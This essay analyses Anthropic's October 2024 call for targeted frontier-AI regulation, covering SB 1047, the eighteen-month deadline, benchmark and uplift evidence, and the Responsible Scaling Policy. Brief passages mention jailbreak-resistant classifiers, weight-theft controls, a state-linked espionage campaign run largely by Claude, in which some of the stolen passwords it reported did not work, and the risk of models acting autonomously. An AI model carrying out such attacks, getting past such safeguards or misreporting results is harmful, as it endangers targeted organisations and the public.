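# Anthropic's October 2024 case for narrowly targeted regulation of frontier AI

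## What Anthropic proposed in October 2024, and why then

Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, a policy statement, on 31 October 2024. It asked governments to act on the most capable AI models within eighteen months, by the end of April 2026, and sketched the kind of law it wanted. Developers of such models would have to publish their safety policies and test results. The law would also give them some incentive to make those policies good, though Anthropic left open the exact form of that incentive. Beyond that, the law should burden developers as little as possible. California enacted much of the publication requirement in 2025 as SB 53. By 2026 Anthropic was asking for more. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* starts from the position that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient".

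### The company, its models and the risks it meant

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the AI assistant Claude. Dario Amodei runs it, and its backers include Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic is a frontier developer because it trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a letter, so nobody can tell from the product what a customer will do with it.

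Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harm on the scale of mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Such harm could happen in two ways. People may misuse a model, for instance to attack computer networks or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or a model may cause the harm itself by acting autonomously in ways nobody asked for. The proposal does not cover deepfakes or child safety, which Anthropic says in the post it addresses by other means.

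In a letter of 23 July to the California legislator Buffy Wicks, Anthropic (2024) conceded that the models of the day were in most cases not yet capable of such harm. But the company thought that they were likely to be soon, given the trend, and that private firms lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk.

### The fight over SB 1047

The letter to Wicks concerned SB 1047, and most of the October post grew out of the debate over that bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and the state Senate passed a first version 32 to 1 in May. A California State Assembly committee described the models it targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million in computing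 power to train.

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer's duties began before training. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write, follow and publish a "safety and security protocol" that explained how it would test for dangers and guard against them. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a CBRN weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from acts by the model itself that would be crimes if a person committed them; or something comparably grave. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

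From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported problems. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation, and could seek fines if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or about $10 million for a model just over the threshold.

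The version before the legislature in July went further, and Anthropic did not support it as it stood. Anthropic did agree with what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that frontier developers should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. It objected to the enforcement. The state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate plan before any harm had occurred (known as pre-harm enforcement), and a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance that developers had to consider. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to write that guidance. It cited its own experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published policy by which it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and the company still found many ambiguities in it during the first product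 launch it covered.

Anthropic proposed that the state step in before a catastrophe only if a developer had no plan, ignored its plan, or made false statements about it, or if catastrophic danger was imminent. If a catastrophe occurred and a poor plan had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made every change it requested, but said it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some of them.

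Wiener amended the bill in mid-August and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The company got roughly half of what it wanted. The final text dropped the Frontier Model Division and a section on uniform pricing that had little to do with catastrophes. It also made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in whether the developer took reasonable care, as Anthropic had asked. But the bill kept the 72-hour deadline, though the company wanted 15 days. Cloud providers still had to check the identity of their largest customers, and the whistleblower rules still covered contractors. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

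In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Amodei wrote that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). Waters (2024), in *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, reported that the company had announced its support, with reservations. That is a little too strong, because Amodei described the bill's benefits and his concerns but did not ask the governor to sign it. One of his concerns was that the Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

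Much of the industry opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener sent the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) argued that CBRN risks are a matter of national security and belong with federal agencies that have the expertise, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would hinder investment, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called its requirements premature. Meta also opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) lists an unusual coalition of supporters: Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety, prominent AI researchers, and more than 125 actors, directors and others in entertainment. The Assembly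 passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed the amended text the next day by 30 to 9.

Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, mainly for a stated reason that differed from the industry's. Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted any scheme to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. It is hard to know how much these objections influenced him, because he also worried in the same message about curtailing innovation, which fits badly with the complaint that the bill covered too few models. He did agree with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before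 acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He recruited outside experts to advise the state and promised to take the matter up with the legislature in its next session.

### The post and its argument

Anthropic published its post a month later. It had revised its RSP only weeks before, after a year of working under it, and the US presidential election was five days away, a piece of timing with which ZDNET's *Anthropic warns of AI catastrophe if governments don't regulate in 18 months* (2024) opens. Anthropic itself does not bring up the presidential race in the post. It does not mention the veto either. SB 1047, it writes, was something it had been "positive about" overall, but the bill was imperfect and failed to win over a "critical mass of stakeholders". This is an odd way to describe a bill that both chambers passed by wide margins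 and one man stopped. It does fit what Anthropic was now after, which was a proposal that the bill's opponents could live with. (Its opinion of SB 1047 later sank: when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic wrote of "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the earlier attempt.)

The post is a short essay followed by six questions and answers, and it contains no draft law. Its argument runs in five steps.

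1. AI systems are becoming more capable very quickly. On one test made of real programming problems, the best score that Anthropic cites rose from about 2% to 49% in a year.
2. Dangerous abilities are therefore close. The extra help that a model gives a would-be attacker, beyond what other software and the internet already give (its uplift), is still fairly small, but Anthropic says that it is growing rapidly.
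3. Late rules will be bad rules. If governments wait, they will legislate in a hurry, and the result may slow progress and fail to prevent the harm as well.
4. A workable scheme already exists. An RSP demands stronger safeguards only when a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, and Anthropic is convinced from its own year of practice that a company can comply with one and stay competitive.
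5. The law should build on such policies. It should require transparency about them, give companies an incentive to make them effective, and be simple and narrowly focused.

Anthropic's conclusion depends on two separate arguments, one for acting soon and one for this particular kind of law. Someone who agrees that dangerous models are close might conclude that governments need the power to license them, which is much more than Anthropic asked for. Someone else might like the RSP as a pattern for legislation but see no reason to rush. Anthropic wanted policymakers, companies and civil society to work out the framework over the following year. It preferred a federal law, but said that the urgency might force individual states to act first.

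Parts of the post read like a reply to Newsom, although Anthropic never names him. He had asked for evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and the first section of the post is mostly test scores. He had also wanted more attention to the setting in which a system is used. In one of the post's six answers, Anthropic says that rules for each use are a poor fit for general chatbots, because customers can use them for almost anything, and that it is better to regulate the safety measures in the underlying model.

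### What changed between August and October

The idea behind the fourth step was by then a year old. Around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in late 2023, Anthropic described its RSP as a prototype for regulation and insisted that the policy was not a substitute for regulation. The fifth step came from the letter to Newsom, which Amodei had ended with three elements he said any law on frontier models should have. Anthropic set out the same three in the post, in the same order and sometimes in nearly the same words.

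| Element | Letter to Newsom, 21 August | Post, 31 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The public should be able to see safety plans and test results; many mechanisms would do | Companies must publish an RSP-like policy, and risk evaluations for each new generation of models; some mechanism must verify them | Far more specific, with an explicit call for verification |
| Incentives | Stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators, or regulation of insurance; perhaps prescriptive rules later | Regulators could name the threats a policy must address, set standards for it, or compare policies and press the weak ones; "indirect" mechanisms are also possible | Liability, private regulators and insurance no longer appear by name; standards from a regulator become an immediate option |
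| Restraint | "Minimize collateral damage": only the burdens needed to prevent the risk | "Simplicity and focus": the same, and the law must be easy to understand and implement | Simplicity is new; a criticism of SB 1047's proponents is gone |

The middle row shows the largest change. In July Anthropic had called shared liability after a catastrophe the core of its proposal. The word "liability" does not appear in the October proposal. It has only one related sentence, about "indirectly incentivizing safe practices", which is broad enough to include liability and insurance but commits the company to neither. Anthropic gave no reason for the change. Waters reported that opponents of SB 1047 had attacked the bill's liability provisions in particular. Anthropic may have avoided the subject because it wanted broad agreement, but that is a guess.

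In July, Anthropic held that the state should neither prescribe nor enforce the contents of a safety plan. The October post included, among other options, a regulator that would "simply specify the standards an RSP must meet". Anthropic was now willing to let government judge a safety policy in advance, but it no longer said what a developer would owe if the policy failed.

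## The eighteen-month deadline and the evidence for it

Anthropic did not explain in the post how it arrived at eighteen months. It cited a series of test scores, a finding by a British government institute, brief statements from its own testers and an earlier warning. The most plausible reconstruction of its reasoning starts from the warning.

In about autumn 2023, Anthropic said that frontier models might pose real risks in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons within two to three years, or between late 2025 and late 2026. A year later, it judged that it was "substantially closer" to those risks because models had improved so quickly at programming and science. The year it allowed for working out a framework, plus six months to get that framework through a legislature, would end in late April 2026, close to the middle of that period.

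If that was the reasoning, the deadline was not cautious, because the law would have come about half a year after the dangers if they had appeared at the early end of the range. Another weakness is that Anthropic published no measurement of the danger itself. It inferred growing danger mostly from rising scores on ordinary tests, and expected the potential for misuse to follow "a similar scaling trend".

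### The programming scores

The main evidence on cyberattacks was SWE-bench, a test in which a model receives a software project and a description of a fault, and has to repair the code. The test does not involve attacking computers. Anthropic listed scores of 1.96% for its own Claude 2 in October 2023, 13.5% for Cognition's programming agent Devin in March 2024, and 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024.

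The first number comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), the paper in which Jimenez, Yang, Wettig and colleagues introduced the test. They collected 2,294 faults that programmers had reported and fixed in twelve open-source projects. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, far more than Claude 2 could read at once, so a simple keyword search picked out some files for it. At the setting where Claude 2 did best, the search found none of the files that needed changing in about two thirds of the tasks. Claude 2 also had to write its repairs without running any code. Its score rose to 4.8% when the researchers gave it the right files.

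The 49% comes from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 and was measured under very different conditions. The newer model could open files, write a script that reproduced the fault, run it, and keep editing until it judged the fault fixed. It was also tested on a different set of tasks. Some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or overly specific checks, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), and OpenAI worked with the test's makers on a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified. That version appeared in August 2024, so Devin's March score must come from the original tasks.

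Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was given both tests, so comparing its results shows how much the conditions matter.

| Model | Original tasks, files picked by keyword search | Verified tasks, model works with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 3.79% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | – | 49.0% |

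Claude 3 Opus scored nearly six times as high in the right-hand column as in the left, so only scores within the same column are comparable. Measured that way, scores nearly doubled from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, then slightly more than doubled over the seven months to October 2024. That is fast progress, and Anthropic could have made its case with those numbers. The 25-fold rise in its post also reflects a change of tools and a change of test.

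In Anthropic's defence, a comparison of each year's best systems should count the tools as progress, because someone who wants to misuse a model in late 2024 gets the version that can search a project and run its own code. The comparison should exclude the effect of the cleaner test set, but the published scores are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of the tools.

The addendum also contained a less impressive result that Anthropic left out of the post. OSWorld tests the ability to operate an ordinary computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The same upgraded model completed 14.9% of its tasks, or 22% with more steps allowed, compared with about 72% for people.

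### The science scores

For its evidence on weapons, Anthropic relied on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the test well. The full set has 448 questions with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. For the hardest part, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, Anthropic quoted scores of 38.8% when the test came out in November 2023, 59.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and 77.3% for OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, compared with 81.2% for human experts.

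This time the questions stayed the same, but OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Anthropic left o1 out of the tables in its October addendum because, it said, the extra computation made comparison difficult. The best score in those tables was 65.0%, for Anthropic's own upgraded model. Nine days later, Anthropic used o1 as the end point of the trend. I think the second choice is right for a policy argument, since an attacker does not care how long a model computes. But with o1 included, a good part of the rise came from one new technique.

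The human figure is the shakiest of the four. The makers of GPQA admitted a question to Diamond only if both of the experts who checked it had answered correctly and most of the non-experts had answered wrongly. On the full set, experts scored 65%. If you pick questions partly because experts got them right, the experts' score on those questions will be too high. (Applied strictly, the rule would give them 100%, so the 81.2% presumably reflects some exceptions.)

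For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI took the better approach of recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 outscored them. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* page, part of a UK government library of AI tests, lists an expert baseline of 69.7%. So the best model of September 2024 was either slightly behind human experts or clearly ahead of them, depending on the baseline. Anthropic quoted the higher baseline, which made the models look weaker, and this counts against any suspicion that it chose every number to cause as much alarm as possible.

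The average also hides something that matters more for the argument. OpenAI broke the results down by subject, for o1 and for its earlier model GPT-4o:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

The biggest gain was in physics and the smallest in biology, the subject of most of the worry about AI and weapons of mass destruction. The 77.3% figure alone does not show how the gains differed by subject.

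The last outside source Anthropic cited was the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had found that several models' answers to science questions were "on par with those given by PhD-level experts". This finding agrees with the GPQA scores, but it is the same type of evidence, since both are based on models' answers to questions.

### Why a high score is not uplift

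Uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(attack succeeds with the model and the internet) − P(attack succeeds with the internet alone)

GPQA measures neither of them, though it does offer a hint. Non-experts with a search engine scored 34% and o1 scored 77%, so on hard science questions the model is clearly more useful than the web. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, and a would-be attacker has to obtain materials, handle them without ruining them, notice when a step has gone wrong, and avoid being caught.

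Suppose a project has five stages, and a beginner has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance of success to 90% in the two stages that depend on book knowledge, but doesn't help with the three that depend on practical skill, the chance of finishing rises to 0.9² × 0.5³, or about 10%. That is a serious increase in danger, though the beginner would still fail about nine times out of ten. A test of book knowledge would measure the improvement in those two stages but not the chance of success in the other three, where the beginner is most likely to fail.

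The gap between test results and real-world ability is narrower for cyberattacks because the whole attack takes place on computers. A model that can write and run code can carry out the stages itself. SWE-bench still tests only software repair, but that involves finding faults, a skill related to finding ones to exploit.

Practitioners who use AI tests for more ordinary purposes have reached a similar view. Those interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) found tests designed for a particular use more helpful than general ones, and did not think any test could replace human evaluation.

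The direct way to measure uplift is to run a trial in which one group gets the model, another gets only the internet, and both attempt the same task. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* describes a trial the company had run for the launch of Claude 3 in March 2024. People below expert level answered advanced questions relevant to biological weapons. One group used Claude 3 without safeguards, another used it with safeguards, and the control group used Google. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a gain in accuracy of more than 25% over Google would be an early warning sign. The group without safeguards showed what the company believed was a "minor uplift" in accuracy and took less time. The group with safeguards showed no change on either measure.

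Anthropic's account is useful, but it gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the gain, so readers can't tell a small but solid effect from noise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for developers who compare a model with people to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them.

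Two other organisations published trials early that year. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students tasks in planning a biological attack, half of them with GPT-4 and half with the internet only. Scores were slightly higher with GPT-4, but the differences were not statistically significant. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had teams draw up attack plans with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. None of the three trials included laboratory work.

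The trials therefore supported Anthropic's October 2024 statement that uplift was "still relatively small". There was much less evidence for the second half of the sentence, that uplift was growing rapidly. The company mentioned "continued progress" in the work of its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, and gave no figures. The October addendum reported improvement on tests of both CBRN knowledge and skills, but concluded that the new model did not need stronger safeguards in any area.

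### How the forecast turned out

The 2023 warning covered two fields, and they have gone differently.

Cyberattack capabilities started from a low level. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 on finding and exploiting software flaws, the model made no meaningful progress without hints. It often misread the code and fell back on generic attacks. It scored 30% on one task, but only with substantial help.

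In November 2025, about two years after the warning, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Claude carried out most of the operation, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions, but some of the passwords it reported obtaining did not work.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, the last of the eighteen months. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reports that the company held back a general release, gave access to a small number of critical-infrastructure providers, and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems before attackers could get similar tools. Within weeks there were reports that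 unauthorised users had gained access to the model anyway. Most of what the public knows about these two episodes comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in having been right. The UK institute provides a partial check, since it tested Mythos Preview itself and found it a step up from earlier models.

I would count this as a success for the forecast, though neither episode was a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. The company had predicted only that models "might" pose "real risks", and it is hard to see how that could have been plainly false by 2026. But in about two years, models went from failing without hints to finding flaws in all the major operating systems, which is the kind of progress that worried people in 2023.

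The evidence on biology is less clear. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make CBRN weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a new product two months later. These decisions had drawbacks for the companies, so they deserve to be taken seriously. But being unable to rule out significant help reflects the limits of a company's knowledge, and is compatible with the model giving a lot of help or none.

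The best direct evidence suggests that AI models provide little uplift, at least to beginners. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted the kinds of task involved in producing a virus in a real laboratory. One group could use the AI models of mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with about 7% of the group without, and the difference was not significant. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks, but those differences were not significant either.

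The trial is partial evidence against the developers' worries. It makes a dramatic effect on novices unlikely for that generation of models, but it can't exclude a moderate one, because so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested beginners, and a trained biologist stuck on one step might benefit much more. The models were already old when the results came out.

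The trial does support the objection to Anthropic's evidence from 2024. Scores on science questions kept rising, so far that Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page now lists the test as archived, with a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026. If uplift tracked such scores, novices with good models should have far outperformed the control group.

Judging by Anthropic's own account, the 2023 warning was right about cyberattacks and probably somewhat early about biology. In his 2026 essay for the company's new proposals, Amodei treated the cyber risk as demonstrated but wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". The three years after the warning end in about autumn 2026.

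### Too late or too early

Even if its forecast was correct, Anthropic's argument about when to legislate still depended on its separate claim that governments that wait will pass "knee-jerk" laws. The post offered no evidence for this claim, not even a historical example.

Events in 2026 only partly support it. When the deadline arrived, no American law let a regulator stop a release, and demands did get harsher after Mythos Preview. Just Security called for licences for the largest training runs and for a power to pause releases while a regulator tests the model. Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block models. Fear of a new capability clearly does shift the debate towards stronger measures. But these are proposals, and strong rules aren't necessarily badly designed.

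Amodei argued in 2026 that waiting had improved the design of regulation. He wrote that the kind of binding measures he now wanted had been difficult to target in 2024, because it was unclear what form the dangers would take and how best to test for them. This is hard to reconcile with the warning that delay would lead to worse law. At the least, Anthropic now accepts that delay has a benefit as well as a drawback, and it did not mention the benefit when it set the deadline.

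Waiting gives lawmakers time to learn what they are regulating. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He writes that when Anthropic set a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, a very likely result was that unimportant requirements took up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest sources of risk were missing from the list. A company that notices this problem can rewrite its voluntary policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

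Amodei's 2026 proposal calls for tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. All but the last have counterparts among the critical harms in SB 1047, so legislators writing an early law in 2024 could already have identified most of the same dangers.

The details would have aged much worse, since a law that set a danger line at some GPQA score would have been useless within two years. Anthropic's own threshold of a 25% gain over using Google was provisional, and the company admitted at the time that nobody could define strict pass marks with high confidence. This suggests that a law should name the dangers early and leave the tests to something easier to amend.

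Such a law is vague, however, because it is written before the facts are in. Just Security notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks without specifying by how much or how anyone will measure the reduction. In practice, the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Another argument for acting early is that some mistakes are permanent. Just Security points out that once a developer has released a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, nobody can withdraw them. A legislature can repeal a clumsy statute, even if slowly, but if a seriously dangerous model is released this way, a good law passed the following year can't undo the release.

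Anthropic's answer to the dilemma was to regulate early but lightly. According to Amodei, transparency rules were meant to keep options open and gather evidence for better-targeted laws later. That approach is sensible, but it requires time between the first law and the second, and the deadline left hardly any. California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, and Mythos Preview appeared three months later. If governments were supposed to learn from the disclosures how to write binding rules before the dangers arrived, eighteen months was too long to wait for those disclosures.

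## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the model for a law

Anthropic wanted a light, early law that would have required other developers to write policies like its own RSP. The version then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024, two weeks before the post, and replaced the first version, from September 2023. In it, Anthropic promises not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

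### How the policy worked in October 2024

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a more dangerous model needs a higher level. Each level has a deployment standard, which limits what people can do with the model, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, meaning they were trained to refuse harmful requests and the company's security could probably stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, a model has to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its weights have to be safe from criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, though not from a government that singles out Anthropic. The company had not yet worked out what would trigger ASL-4.

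The policy had two capability thresholds, which determined when a model had to move to a higher safety level. A model would cross the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The baseline was what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

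The threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, which meant fitting two years of growth into one. The company estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after the main training contributed another 3-fold (an informal guess). Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth in one would be roughly 1,000-fold (35²).

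The policy set no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic put them on a list of abilities to watch because it could not yet say what level of ability would be dangerous or which safeguards would fit. This is awkward because cyberattacks were the first item of evidence in the October post.

A new model went through the policy like this:

1. Staff check whether it is notably more capable than the last model that had full testing. The trigger is either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements in how people tune and prompt the model.
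2. If it is, they draw up threat models: who might do harm, by what route, and which difficult steps the model would have to help with.
3. They test the model on those steps. They have to assume that an attacker could steal the model or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, so they test versions without safety training and add the tools a realistic attacker would have.
4. They write up the results in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report shows that the model is far enough below each threshold.
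5. If it does not, Anthropic treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold and applies the ASL-3 safeguards. A Safeguards Report goes to the same two people, and staff check whether the model needs ASL-4 as well.
6. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic uses stopgaps, such as blocking the model's answers in one field. If those are not enough, it withdraws the model or deletes the weights. It also pauses the training of any equally capable model until the ASL-3 security is in place.

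The best part of this design is where it places the burden of proof. Anthropic must put safeguards in place unless it can show that a model isn't dangerous, and if the evidence is unclear, it must assume that the model is.

The policy is weakest on who judges the evidence. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, see the decision before a release, but the policy gives them no vote on it. An outside firm reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year and checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

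### The CBRN threshold in practice

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to require the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed at ASL-2 but had improved on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Anthropic therefore began building the ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether the next model would need them, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

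The most direct test was an uplift trial, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card, the document that reports how a developer tested a model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Claude group 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. It had several other tests too:

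| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules out the need for ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 |
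| Virology questions with images | The expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model was |
| Designing virus DNA that gets past the screening of DNA suppliers | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Workable designs and evasive designs, but never both in one |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

These results are mixed. In the trial, the model was within the safe limit, and every participant made critical errors. On one of the virology tasks, it exceeded the upper threshold. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the model for three days, thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail.

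The trial was also too small to support a firm conclusion. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. If the internet group had scored 20% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 3.15, which is over the limit.

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 and announced the new safeguards on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It stressed that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had an uplift of 1.70 times in the same trial and stayed at ASL-2.

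Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined this decision from outside, along with the biological tests of seven other developers. They could not tell where Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5 came from. They also noticed that five times 25% is 125%, so if the score stops at 100%, no model could have reached the upper limit. (Anthropic gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means a gain of 80 points, it has the same problem.) Since the grading rubric is secret, they had to take the results largely on trust. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating the safeguards, because a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, while a good result is ambiguous. The policy allocates the burden of proof in the same way, and in this case it worked as designed.

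The process was rather narrow for a threshold that covers four kinds of weapon. Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself and relied on government institutes for them. An agency of the US Department of Energy did the nuclear and radiological testing, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The new filters were also narrow, covering only biological weapons at first.

Those filters are separate language models, called classifiers, that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. They are mainly designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably defeat all of a model's protections. They are not designed to stop every leak of a single fact, because building a weapon would take many exchanges over a long time. Anthropic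 pays outsiders who report a universal jailbreak and tries to strengthen the classifiers against it within days or weeks. Vetted customers with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees need a second person's approval each time they access the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, copying them out would take long enough that someone might notice. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days. The policy had anticipated that 5–10% of employees would have to work on security, and the share in May 2025 was 5.2%.

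### Three benefits, on the company's word

In the October post, Anthropic claimed that responsible scaling policies have three benefits. They make developers invest in security and testing before problems arise; several of Anthropic's teams had to step up hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the requirements. They force developers to turn abstract worries into specific threat models that affect their daily business. They also lead developers to document their safeguards internally, which at Anthropic produced much of the work needed for its voluntary commitments to governments. The most important claim for a law was that companies can comply "while remaining competitive in the marketplace".

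The evidence for these claims was Anthropic's own experience. Anthropic gave no cost or hiring figures and did not describe how any other company had fared. There is also no way to know what it would have done without a policy. As the post mentions elsewhere, better security protects a company's trade secrets, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to hire security staff anyway.

A bigger problem with the claim about competitiveness is that none of Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold when it made the claim. For a year it had tested models and found that they needed nothing beyond ASL-2, which is the easiest part of the policy. Even in that part, Anthropic had admitted to four lapses two weeks before the post. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Staff had replaced one set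 of tasks without updating the policy, and in one field the tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. That is surely right about the three-day delay, but leaving out step-by-step reasoning is more worrying because it can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is.

The experience with Claude Opus 4 gave the claim better support. Anthropic (2026) wrote that ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and that the standard had pushed it to build more accurate classifiers. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but the safeguards exist and the company kept selling the model, so the 2024 claim seems to have been correct for ASL-3.

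### What a legislator could copy

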